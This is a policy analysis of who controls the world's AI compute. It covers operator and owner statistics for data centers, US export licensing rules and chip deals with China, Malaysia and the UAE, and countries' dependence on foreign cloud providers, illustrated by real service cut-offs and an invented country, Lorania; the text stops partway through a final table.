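Richardson and colleagues recorded operators directly in their study of data centers outside the United States. In mid-2024 they searched for projects in 193 countries using Perplexity, an AI search tool. They asked the same question for each country, whether it had any "sovereign compute projects", and gave examples that included supercomputers and partnerships with large companies. Where Perplexity found nothing clear, they tried Google and industry databases. They checked every entry by hand and recorded 26 variables for each project. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in total.

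The wording of the question probably affected the sample. A search for "sovereign" projects and partnerships with large companies is more likely to find a ministry's deal with Microsoft than a local firm's data center, so the American share may be overstated.

Richardson and colleagues counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services from it. They started with a list of well-known companies, including Amazon, Huawei and the French firm Orange, which they treated as operators by default, then checked each case and removed companies that had supplied only money or hardware. One difficulty is that this definition covers both running a building and running a cloud, which are different jobs. Equinix is on the same list as Amazon, but it mainly rents space and power to companies that bring their own servers. It can cut off the electricity but can't control which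 users log in.

The study reports the share of all projects that each nationality operates and the share of all investment that goes to those projects.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, at home or abroad | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Chinese, outside China only | 6% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
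| Domestic, other than Chinese | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| None identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

Projects with an American operator make up 18% of all projects but 48% of the investment, so they are on average about four times as large as the others. The American share of investment is higher, at 56%, among projects that the sources described as having AI uses.

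The American share of investment depends on who the unidentified operators in the last row are. It would be 48% if none of them were American and 84% if all of them were. For AI projects the range is 56% to 81%. American companies account for 75% of the investment for which the operator is known, but their share of the rest may differ, since Microsoft's involvement in a project, for example, tends to be publicized.

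Richardson and colleagues also report that foreign companies operate the data centers that account for about 53% of the investment. That figure is the sum of the American share (48%) and the Chinese share (5%), but most of the Chinese share comes from companies operating inside China. Counting those companies as domestic lowers the foreign share to about 49% and raises the domestic share from 11% to about 15%.

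American involvement looks larger still if one includes companies that only finance a project, own it or supply its hardware. By this measure, US companies were involved in 68% of all investment and 93% of AI investment. Every AI project with public information about its chips used American-designed ones.

Richardson and colleagues published the conference version of the study in July 2026, but they stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024. At recent growth rates, about nine tenths of the world's AI compute has been installed in the two years since. The sample covers some of that growth because it includes planned projects, but sources reported delays, cancellations or trouble finding customers for 12% of the projects, and for 30% of those in Malaysia.

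Investment can also be a poor stand-in for compute. The Abu Dhabi cloud has a listed budget of $3.54 billion. If its 4,000 chips are B200s, at 2.5 H100e each, the project has about 10,000 H100e and costs roughly $350,000 per H100e. In the Supermicro smuggling case, servers cost about $17,700 per H100e. Weighting by investment would make the Abu Dhabi project look about twenty times as powerful as the same number of chips bought at the Supermicro price, presumably because its budget covers much besides chips.

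### Owners and users of chips

Epoch AI estimates who owns AI chips from chip sales, not from a list of data centers. Nvidia has told investors that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data center revenue, and Epoch AI uses analysts' estimates to divide that half among them. Bloomberg's analysts estimated that Microsoft accounted for 19% of Nvidia's total revenue. Data center products brought in about 88% of the total, so Microsoft's share of data center revenue was 19/0.88, or about 21%.

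Epoch AI checks these shares against the buyers' capital spending. Analysts put Meta at about 11% of Nvidia's data center revenue in 2024. If that share had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia products would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending while Meta was investing heavily in AI. Epoch AI found this implausible and raised the share to about 13%. It then applies each company's share to its estimate of Nvidia's chip sales, excluding chips made for China.

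Ownership of other chips is simpler to assign. Epoch AI credits Google with its own TPUs, Amazon with its Trainium chips, and Chinese customers as a group with everything Huawei sells. The rest goes into a category called "Other", which contains a significant minority of the world's AI compute. The data are not detailed enough to divide that category among countries, so they can't provide a complete table of compute by the owner's nationality.

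OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear as owners in Epoch AI's dataset because they rent nearly all their chips. Microsoft, Oracle and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave supply most of OpenAI's compute, and Amazon and Google supply most of Anthropic's. Epoch AI credits rented chips to the cloud company because the dataset tracks ownership, not use. Separating the two is useful because when a lease ends, the lab loses access to the chips and the cloud company can rent them to somebody else. But during the lease, the lab decides what most of those chips do from day to day, so crediting the cloud company overstates its immediate control.

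"Owner" also has a looser meaning here than in law. Outside investors own part of some data centers that Epoch AI attributes entirely to xAI, and Meta's planned Hyperion site will have a similar arrangement. Under a strict legal definition, the owner would sometimes be an investment fund that does not operate the machines.

The ownership figures do not show how much of each owner's compute goes to different users. Google's chips, for example, serve its AI lab Google DeepMind, its search and advertising businesses, and outside cloud customers. Epoch AI's separate dataset on compute use, published in July 2026, fills this gap for leading developers. Adding the owners' and users' totals would count many chips twice, since a chip that Amazon owns and Anthropic rents is counted in both. The users data also leave out ministries, universities and ordinary companies, which matter for national access.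 Many of these use machines in another country, and the World Bank estimates that the United States supplies 87% of the world's cloud computing exports.

### Jurisdiction by territory and by nationality

Governments can claim legal authority over a data center on the basis of two of these attributes, its site and its operator. Lawyers call such a basis a jurisdictional hook. Under the territorial principle of international law, a state may regulate conduct that takes place on its territory or has substantial effects there, so the host country has a claim over every data center within its borders. Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its own citizens and companies even when they act abroad. The United States can therefore claim authority over an Oracle data center in Abu Dhabi through Oracle. The United States and China both have laws that require their companies to hand over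 data wherever they store it.

Richardson and colleagues combine the two principles to estimate how much of the world's compute the US government could reach. They take a figure of 54% for the share located in the United States, from the market research firm Synergy Research Group, and add the American-operated part of the rest:

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 0.76

Using the 56% share for AI projects gives 80%. However, the 54% covers all hyperscale data centers, including those that do no AI work. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI compute is in the United States and 10% is in China, which leaves 18% elsewhere. If American companies run 56% of that 18% and nothing in China, their total is 82%.

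These percentages measure legal claims. A host state can send inspectors or police to a building on its territory, while a foreign state has to give orders to the company. Lehdonvirta and colleagues note that such orders are hard to enforce and that other states may contest them. The percentages also overlap. The United Arab Emirates has a claim over the same Oracle machines, so adding up every state's share would give far more than 100% of the world's compute.

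### One country under five rules

Suppose a country called Lorania has three data centers with 100,000 H100e between them.

| Site | H100e | Owner | Operator | Chips | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor | 60,000 | American cloud company | The same company | Nvidia | Foreign AI developer 45,000; Loranian firms 15,000 |
| Valley | 30,000 | Loranian telephone company | American cloud company | Nvidia | Loranian banks and ministries 20,000; foreign firms 10,000 |
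| Capital | 10,000 | Loranian government | Loranian state agency | Huawei | Loranian researchers 10,000 |

Lorania's "national compute" then depends on which attribute decides nationality.

| Rule | What counts as Loranian | Total H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Site | All three data centers | 100,000 |
| Owner | Valley and Capital | 40,000 |
| Operator | Capital | 10,000 |
| Chip supplier | Nothing | 0 |
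| User | Part of Harbor, part of Valley, all of Capital | 45,000 |

A count of cloud regions gives yet another result. If the American company is in the census and sells services to the public from both Harbor and Valley, Lorania has two AI-equipped regions on its territory and none with a domestic provider. Capital, the one data center that Lorania runs for itself, isn't counted because only researchers can use it.

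The share of data centers a country operates also depends on how they are weighted. Lorania operates one of its three data centers, Capital, which gives it 33% by count but only 10% by compute. Suppose Harbor cost $2.4 billion, Valley $1.2 billion, and Capital, which is in an expensive new government building, $0.9 billion. Lorania's share by investment is then 20%.

Some changes affect only one total. If a Loranian company rents 25,000 H100e in a neighboring country, the total by user rises to 70,000 and the other totals do not change. If the telephone company takes over operation of Valley, the total by operator rises from 10,000 to 40,000, although the chips' location and ownership stay the same.

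Lorania has a territorial claim over all 100,000 H100e, and the United States has a claim over the 90,000 at Harbor and Valley through the American company's nationality. In a dispute between the two governments, the company would face contradictory orders about 90% of the country's compute. Only Capital's 10,000 H100e have a Loranian site, owner, operator and user, and Lorania would still need Huawei to replace them when they wear out.

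## Export licences and chip deals as measures of access

Almost every country that wants more AI chips needs American-designed ones, so its access to compute depends partly on US export law. The law sorts countries into categories, each with its own rules. These categories are public and cover the whole world, so they are convenient to use as a score of access.

### What an export licence permits

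A licence lets a company send particular goods to a particular recipient. US rules cover exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers between parties inside a foreign country. A licence doesn't oblige the company to sell, and the buyer's own government may still refuse to let the chips in. US law keeps licence applications confidential, so outsiders mostly see the rules and what companies or officials choose to announce.

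The US Bureau of Industry and Security places countries in lettered groups. Group A:5 is mostly for close allies. The D groups are for countries that raise a specific concern, such as missile technology (D:4), or are under a US arms embargo (D:5, which includes China, Russia and Iran). Depending on the destination, a shipment of AI chips may need no licence, may need one that officials consider case by case, or may face a "presumption of denial", which means officials refuse nearly every application. A researcher could code these outcomes as 2, 1 and 0.

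The printed rules can differ from the enforced ones for a long time. The 2025 rules required a licence for sending the most powerful chips almost anywhere. But the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) explains that, under guidance from May 2025 and May 2026, the Bureau enforced this only for certain D groups and for companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. Brazil is in none of those groups, so a researcher working from the printed text would have coded it as restricted for a year and a half while its companies could import chips freely.

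### The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025

The worldwide requirement came from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in its last week. It came closer than any other rule to giving each country an official number. Harithas (2025), in *The AI Diffusion Framework*, describes its three tiers:

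| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 allies, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan | Unlimited |
| 2 | Most of the world, including India, Poland and the UAE | 49,901 H100e per country through 2027, plus exceptions |
| 3 | Arms-embargoed countries, including China and Russia | Presumption of denial |

Every Tier 2 country had the same cap, so at the cap India would have had one H100e for about every 29,000 people and Yemen one for about every 800.

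The exceptions also allowed more chips than the cap did. A Tier 2 company that met strict security standards could have built up about 320,000 H100e by the end of 2027, more than six times its country's cap. Companies from Tier 1 countries could have obtained a general authorisation to build in Tier 2 countries, though American ones could have put no more than 7% of their compute in any one country. An American company with 3 million H100e could have placed 210,000 in Malaysia, four times Malaysia's cap. The cap would mainly have limited local companies without special approval, so it would have been a poor guide to how many chips a country hosted.

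The rule never took practical effect. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies had 120 days from publication to comply, until 15 May 2025. On 13 May the Bureau, by then under the Trump administration, announced that it would not enforce the rule. It formally rescinded the rule in November 2026. Country scores based on the rule's tiers therefore measured limits that buyers never faced.

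### H200 sales to China

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that companies could sell Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China if they paid the US government a 25% fee, according to JD Supra (2026), a legal news site. The rule that followed (Federal Register, 2026) took effect on 15 January 2026 and replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for these two chips and less powerful ones.

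The conditions require the exporter to certify that the sales will not delay orders from American customers or take factory capacity away from them. The exporter may not ship more than half as much of a product to China and Macau as it has shipped to customers in the United States. A US laboratory with no stake in the deal has to test a sample from each shipment. The buyer has to screen its own customers so that prohibited parties can't use the chips remotely.

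The policy covers only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. A Chinese company can therefore apply for H200s in Shanghai, while an application to send the same chips to its subsidiary in Johor still faces a presumption of denial, a difference that a single code for "China" would not record.

The 50% limit implies a maximum number of H200s that Nvidia could export to China. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) estimated that Nvidia had sold two million H200s and assumed that 85% had gone to American customers. Half of those American sales is 850,000 chips, or 850,000 H100e. By Epoch AI's figures, that is about 70% of the AI compute China had legally imported or made itself by the end of 2025.

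These 850,000 chips are the most that US officials may approve, and China may end up using far fewer. The Chinese government must also approve the imports, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting its approval. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, notes that US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China. Under that definition, the chips were already in China even though they had not reached mainland data centers.

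### The November 2026 rule on remote access

Until recently, US export controls applied mostly to physical chips, so Chinese companies could rent chips in Malaysia that they could not import. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the US Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user.

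The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, changes this. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data center in the world if they know that it provides, or will provide, a "significant volume" of compute to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau. The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The National Law Review (2026) gives the threshold as more than 12 million aggregate TPP, meaning the sum of the TPP of all the chips that these customers can use. In H100s, that is

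12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760.

A cluster of 760 H100s is small. It would fill about 95 eight-chip servers and draw roughly one megawatt with cooling, compared with the 68.4 megawatts that Megaspeed was due to rent in Malaysia. At peak speed, it would need more than two years to perform 10²⁶ operations, which the Diffusion Rule treated as the frontier of model training. WilmerHale notes that the 760-chip threshold is also less than half of what the Diffusion Rule let a company export without a licence as a small order.

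The Bureau adds up capacity across data centers that share workloads, so splitting a cluster among several buildings doesn't avoid the control. The rule also applies to access through an intermediary. Its main exception is for compute used exclusively for commercial recommender systems, such as the software that ranks videos or products for each user. WilmerHale notes that the exception excludes systems that generate new content. ByteDance might be able to keep some of its rented chips in Johor under this exception if it uses them only for recommendations.

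The rule also extends US licensing requirements to chips already installed. If a data center in Johor starts renting 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer, the change of use counts as a transfer within the country and needs a licence, even if the operator had no part in importing the chips. Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face "future export restrictions". An operator could ignore the requirement and keep its machines running, but it would risk losing its supply of new chips.

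It is uncertain whether this part of the rule would survive a court challenge. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau of Industry and Security had supported a bill to give it explicit power over remote access, which Congress has not passed. The government also seems to have been divided. The Bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as written by, and at the direction of, the Treasury and the National Security Council, although export controls are normally the Commerce Department's job.

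A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil for any use. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that the Commerce Secretary judged these countries to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Officials review applications case by case. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if their suppliers send the Bureau monthly reports of each transaction, including the product, quantity, TPP and final destination. These reports could give a much better count of Malaysia's chips than customs data, but the Bureau may never publish them.

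*Controls In The Cloud*, a 1 December 2026 summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the rule as still in force and mentions no amendments. The Bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise the rule afterwards.

### The UAE's approved recipients

The United Arab Emirates shows how little a country's group can tell. In July 2026 the Bureau moved it out of D:4 and into A:5, alongside close US allies. The published reasons include military cooperation against Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, as well as the country's own export controls. None of this made chips licence-free for the country as a whole. Licence-free access is only for recipients on a list, which Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026) sets out:

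- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned companies.
- Eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI.
- Two Emirati companies, G42 and Core42, for 270 days.

Eight of the ten companies named on the list are American. The other two, G42 and Core42, have until 6 April 2027 to become "U.S. companies" or apply to stay on it. Other Emirati firms have to ask the Bureau for an advisory opinion, a process that the National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) calls undefined. Until they get one, they need licences, as they did before the upgrade.

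The November rule kept this arrangement, which Holland & Knight describes as a new licence requirement for the UAE with an exception for approved entities. In July the Bureau had relied on the old worldwide requirement to keep control of the most powerful chips going to the UAE. The November rule abolished that requirement, which is probably why the Bureau had to add a new one for the UAE.

The list also affects who inside the UAE can get chips. The army, unlike an ordinary startup, can import them without a licence. As of 2025, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother and national security adviser, chaired both G42 and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company. MGX isn't on the list, but the Bureau has promised to look favourably on licence applications that involve it. The upgrade improved the UAE's access, but much of that access went to the government, one member of the ruling family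 and foreign companies.

### From announcement to operation in the Gulf

A chip deal passes through several stages, and its size can shrink at each one. In May 2025 the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for AI cooperation. Reuters reported at the time that the agreement might let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies building data centers there. The licences and deliveries that became public later that year were much smaller.

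| Stage | Quantity in the UAE | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Reported plan, May 2025 | 500,000 advanced chips a year | 1.25 million a year |
| G42's share of the plan | 100,000 chips a year | 250,000 a year |
| G42's licence, November 2025 | Up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s | 87,500 |
| Microsoft's licences, September 2025 | Equivalent of 60,400 Nvidia A100s | 19,000 |
| Chips Microsoft had already accumulated by then | Equivalent of 21,500 A100s | 6,800 |

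The conversions assume 2.5 H100e for each of the newest chips and 0.32 for an A100. The rows concern different companies, so subtracting one from another would not give the number of missing chips. G42's licence can fairly be compared with its own share of the plan, and it covered about a third of one year's quota. None of the rows shows how many chips were in use. The Abu Dhabi government cloud that Oracle runs, which appears to be operating, has a little over 4,000 chips.

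In May 2025 Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, announced plans with Nvidia for several hundred thousand chips over five years, beginning with 18,000 GB300s. In November the Commerce Department authorised Humain to buy up to 35,000 chips, the same number as G42, and attached security and reporting requirements to both approvals. Measuring Saudi access by the announcement gives a figure several times larger than measuring it by the licence, and neither figure shows how many chips are in Saudi data centers.

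The UAE's approvals also came with a financial condition. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026) reports that the country reaffirmed a commitment to make matching investments in American AI infrastructure. To get chips, the UAE must therefore also fund compute in the United States, which a count of its imports would miss.

Since July 2026, the listed recipients, including G42, have been able to import chips without applying for a licence, so there will be no new licences to announce for them. Counting licences works best for countries that the United States restricts, and it stops working once the United States exempts a buyer. A falling number of licences could mean that a country has lost access or that its buyers no longer need licences.

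### Coding three countries

A licence record is more useful if the coder keeps its parts separate. Five fields cover most of what matters: the policy for the destination, the recipients that get special treatment, the quantity, the conditions, and revocability, meaning who can withdraw the permission and whether this affects chips already installed. The quantity should always carry its stage, so that nobody adds an announcement to a delivery. This is how China, Malaysia and the UAE would look in December 2026:

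| Field | China | Malaysia | UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | Case by case up to the H200's class; presumption of denial above it | Licence, case by case | Licence, with a list of exempt recipients |
| Recipient | No exempt group; military and other prohibited users excluded | US-headquartered recipients exempt | Government agencies, eight US companies, G42 and Core42 exempt |
| Quantity | Permitted: up to half of US shipments, perhaps 850,000 H200s | No published cap | No published cap for exempt recipients |
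| Conditions | Testing in the US, customer screening, 25% fee | Monthly reports on exempt shipments; limit on Chinese customers | Matching investment in the US; limit on Chinese customers |
| Revocability | Bureau can refuse new licences | Bureau can refuse new licences; a change of customers can require a licence for installed chips | As in Malaysia, and the Bureau can remove names from the list |

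The "limit on Chinese customers" is the 12 million TPP threshold, above which a data center needs a licence. It also applies to the UAE's approved recipients, because their status does not exempt them from controls on how the chips are used.

These fields don't add up to a single score, because the answer depends on who is asking. Take the 0, 1 and 2 from earlier and apply them to different buyers of an Nvidia B300, which is too powerful for the new China policy:

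| Buyer | In China | In Malaysia | In the UAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Private local company with no special status | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Microsoft | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Subsidiary of a Chinese company | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The UAE's move to A:5 makes no difference to an ordinary local company, which still needs a licence, as it would in Malaysia. The gap between the UAE and Malaysia comes almost entirely from the top row. For an H200, all four entries for China would rise to 1, provided the buyer was not a prohibited user. A startup would then have the same code in all three countries, but a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia or the UAE would stay at 0.

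The codes leave out how officials use their discretion. A code of 1 could mean approval within a month or a wait of two years, and only approval rates and waiting times by country would show the difference. The codes also change faster than access does. Poland and Malaysia were both in Tier 2 in January 2025, with the same cap. The cap was never enforced, and since November 2026 Malaysia has needed licences while Poland has not. Over the same period, the number of chips in each country depended mostly on power, land and customer demand. Changes in category are better evidence of a country's relations with Washington, and of how easily it could add chips, than of what it can use today.

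The exemption for American recipients will probably also affect who operates future data centers. Suppose a Malaysian telephone company and Microsoft both want to build one in Johor. Microsoft can order its chips straight away, while the telephone company has to apply for a licence and wait. If this happens with many projects, Malaysia will have more chips but Malaysian companies will run a smaller share of them, and the country's banks, universities and ministries will rent more of their compute from American cloud companies.

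## Dependence on foreign cloud providers

Banks and ministries that rent compute from a foreign company depend on that company every day, not only when they need new chips. The provider can remotely cut off their access to installed chips within minutes.

### Ways to cut off a data center

A cloud data center runs on software called a control plane, which checks who may log in, assigns machines to customers and starts their jobs. The provider may run parts of this software from another country, and its engineers patch and repair the system remotely. The provider can withdraw each of these services separately. The speeds below are rough engineering estimates for a large cluster of Nvidia chips.

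| What the provider withdraws | What happens, and how fast | Could local staff keep the machines running? |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's account | The control plane rejects logins and stops jobs within minutes or hours | Only if they can take over the control plane |
| Identity server | Existing logins expire within hours and users can't renew them | Yes, if they have a local identity server ready |
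| Licence server | The software refuses new jobs once its licence lapses, after days or weeks | Until the licence lapses, and then only with other software |
| Encryption keys | Stored data and models become unreadable, at the latest when machines restart | Yes, if the customer holds the keys |
| Remote administration | Faults pile up over days or weeks | Yes, if they have administrator rights and training |
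| Software updates | Security holes stay open and newer models may not run, over months | Yes, more safely if they disconnect from the internet |
| Spare parts | Broken chips and power supplies stay broken, over months or years | Yes, on a shrinking number of machines |

There is little published evidence on these speeds. tportal's *Hrvatska je izložena potencijalno pogubnom američkom 'kill switchu'*, a Croatian news report, cites a Swedish estimate that American cloud software would remain usable for up to 30 days after sanctions, until its licences lapsed.

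A ministry that holds its own encryption keys can stop its cloud provider from reading its data, but the keys don't keep the service running. If the provider closes the account, the ministry loses access to the machines that store its data.

The technicians who replace disks and cables on site usually have no administrator rights. They could wipe the servers and install open-source software, but this would take weeks or months on Nvidia machines and be much harder on Google's TPUs, which depend on Google's own software. Some servers also check at start-up that their software carries the provider's digital signature, which could block the replacement software.

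A provider can also degrade a service without ending it, for example by cutting a customer's quota or answering its support requests slowly. Outsiders would find this much harder to detect than a closed account.

### Documented cut-offs

The best-known cases concern email, office software and storage, not AI clusters inside the customer's country, but they are still useful evidence of who gives the orders and how quickly companies act.

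In spring 2022 the United States sanctioned Amsterdam Trade Bank, a Dutch bank with Russian owners. The bank's staff lost access to Microsoft's Outlook and Azure, and its banking services stopped, according to MTV Uutiset's *Suomalaismeppi*, a Finnish news report. The report attributes the cut-off to an American court order, which is doubtful because US sanctions bind American companies without one. The bank went bankrupt that April.

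The case of Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), is more famous and more disputed. President Trump imposed sanctions on him in February 2025. In May, the Associated Press article *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (2025) cited court staff who said that Microsoft had cancelled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service. Microsoft (2025) replied that it had never suspended its services to the ICC as a whole and that it had been in touch with the court throughout the process that led to the official's "disconnection", but it didn't say who had disconnected him.

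Hugh Milward, a Microsoft vice-president, went further in February 2026, telling the British House of Commons Business and Trade Committee that the decision was the ICC's, not Microsoft's (*Oral evidence*, 2026). According to Briefly's *Microsoft asks UK Parliament to correct US sanction evidence*, Microsoft later apologised to the committee for an inaccuracy and asked it to correct the record, but maintains that the court decides which of its users have access.

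It is therefore unclear who switched off the account, but either way, an American sanction led to a court official in the Netherlands losing his email. If the ICC did it, it was presumably trying to avoid trouble for itself or its supplier, in which case the threat of a cut-off was enough. The court has since moved to openDesk, an open-source office package from a German state-owned company. Dutch lawmakers responded by petitioning their government to move to 30% Dutch or European cloud services by 2029, according to Computer Weekly's *This rise of the splinternet?*.

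The order can also come from a government with no authority over either the customer or the provider's headquarters. On 18 July 2025 the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner that is partly owned by Russia's Rosneft and owns about 8% of India's refining capacity. Within ten days Microsoft had suspended its services to Nayara. Employees lost Outlook and Teams, and the company turned to the Indian provider Rediff for email, according to Outlook Business' *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*. Nayara also said it had lost access to its own data, and S&P Global quotes it as blaming Microsoft's "unilateral interpretation" of the sanctions.

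Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, which issued a notice to Microsoft on 28 July. Microsoft restored the services within days and Nayara withdrew its petition (Thyagarajan, *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*). In a brief public explanation, Microsoft said it was committed to its customers in India and was in discussions with the EU (Free Press Journal, *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of*). The refinery also cut its output that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to full fuel tanks and to shipowners who wanted to end their contracts, not to the loss of software.

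In the Israeli case, Microsoft enforced its own terms of service. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls collected through mass surveillance. Seven weeks later, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defence ministry. The storage was in the Netherlands. Microsoft continued to supply the ministry with other services. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* cites press reports that the ministry planned to move the data to a competing cloud.

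In the clearest example from 2026, OpenAI shelved Stargate UK, a planned data center project that was part of Britain's ambitions for sovereign AI. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford review (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), describes the decision as unilateral. A national plan that counted the project as British compute would have had to remove it, though nobody had ordered OpenAI to withdraw.

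### Sovereign-cloud designs

Cloud companies sell "sovereign" services partly in response to fears of such cut-offs. Meinhardt and colleagues sort the American offers into clouds that the provider operates with extra controls, clouds that a local entity operates, and clouds that run disconnected. They put Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud with the locally operated ones, although Amazon owns it. Separating ownership from staffing makes the difference clearer:

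| Design | Operator's owner | Who can hold the keys | Administrators | Can it run disconnected? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Sovereign Public Cloud | Microsoft | Customer | Microsoft | No |
| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | Amazon, through German subsidiaries | Customer or operator | Amazon staff resident in the EU | From Amazon's global cloud, but it still needs Amazon's software |
| S3NS and Bleu, in France | French companies, using Google's and Microsoft's technology | Customer or operator | The French operators | Probably for a time, until it needs updates |
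| Google Distributed Cloud, Microsoft Sovereign Private Cloud | Often the customer or a local contractor | Customer | Local staff with security clearance | Yes |
| OVHcloud and STACKIT | European companies | Customer or operator | The European companies | Needs no American operator, but still needs foreign chips |

Local administrators offer limited protection if an American company owns their employer, because the owner can still instruct them. Local ownership helps more, but S3NS and Bleu run software that they did not write and can't easily maintain alone.

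The disconnected designs do best against a sudden cut-off, and providers are expanding them. In October 2026 Microsoft added disconnected operation with local AI, customer-held keys and European oversight of its operators, according to Frontier Research's *Microsoft Is Putting Borders Back in the Cloud* (2026). Frontier Research warns of a gap between operational control and real independence from the supplier. Milward was also cautious about Azure Local, Microsoft's software for customers' own premises, saying it could run disconnected "over a period of time" and for certain types of workload.

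The European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework, published in October 2025, rates a cloud service on eight objectives, including ownership, jurisdiction, operations and supply chain. Each objective is rated from 0 (full control from outside the EU) to 4 (full EU control). A buyer sets a minimum level for each objective, then compares the bids that pass by a weighted score in which supply chain counts most. In April 2026 the EU awarded contracts worth up to €180 million over six years to four providers and consortiums, according to ITPro's *US cloud 'kill switch' is as dangerous as ransomware, European businesses fear*.

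The score is more useful for buying cloud services than for predicting which ones would keep running after a cut-off. One of the eight objectives is environmental sustainability, so a provider could raise its score by using cleaner power without being able to run any longer on its own.

### Whether these offers reduce dependence

Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that the American offers often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence. A country that buys a complete system from Nvidia may own its data center, but switching to AMD's chips later would mean rewriting much of its code. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their services in Europe, but Meinhardt and colleagues read this as an admission that American orders can still apply to those services.

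In the providers' defence, Milward argued that a company that willingly cut off its customers would not stay in business for long, and that the United States has little interest in damaging one of its largest exports. This makes a general cut-off of an ally unlikely, but it is less reassuring for a single official, bank or refinery, since losing one such customer costs the provider little. Meinhardt and colleagues also find that most of the providers' offers help keep sensitive data in the country, and that many give local developers their first access to AI chips.

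In *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) argue that almost no country could build every layer of AI for itself, because the supply chain has concentrated chokepoints from minerals to models. Domestic systems may also be more expensive, slower or less secure than foreign ones. They recommend "managed interdependence", in which a country maps its dependencies at each layer, buys from several suppliers, and insists on standards that let it move its work between them.

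How much it helps to use several providers depends on who orders the cut-off. If Microsoft alone closes an account, the customer can move to Amazon, much as the Israeli ministry reportedly planned to switch providers. If Washington gives the order, it binds Microsoft, Amazon and Google, so a country that divides its work equally among the three faces the same political risk as one that uses only one of them. Meinhardt and colleagues write that the most viable rivals to the big American companies are also American.

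Many participants in this debate have a stake in it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft donate to the Brookings Institution, which published the paper by Tanner and colleagues, and have funded the Stanford institute behind the other review. Both institutions say donors don't influence their findings, and the Stanford conclusions are unflattering to the companies. On the other side, the survey in ITPro's report comes from Proton, which sells alternatives to American services. In it, 55% of 1,500 businesses in Britain, France and Germany said they couldn't last more than a day without cloud and digital services.

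### The continued-operation test

A direct way to measure this dependence is to ask what share of the compute inside a country would still be usable one day, one month and one year after a cut-off. For a country with several sites,

U(t) = Σ sᵢ × rᵢ(t),

where sᵢ is site i's share of the country's compute before the cut-off and rᵢ(t) is the fraction of that site which people in the country can still direct after time t. "Usable" should mean that they can start a new job and get the results, since an old job that is still running may stop at the next fault. The test also has to specify who orders the cut-off.

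Lorania, the invented country, has 100,000 H100e at three sites. An American company owns and runs the Harbor site. It also runs Valley, which a Loranian telephone company owns. A Loranian state agency runs Capital on Huawei chips. Suppose the US government orders all American companies to stop serving Lorania.

Harbor and Valley lock their users out on the first day. The state seizes Harbor, and its engineers get 30% of the machines working again within a year. The telephone company owns Valley's chips, so it starts rebuilding at once and recovers 10% in a month and 70% in a year. All these percentages are assumptions. Capital continues as before because Huawei still supplies parts.

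| H100e still usable | Before | One day | One month | One year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
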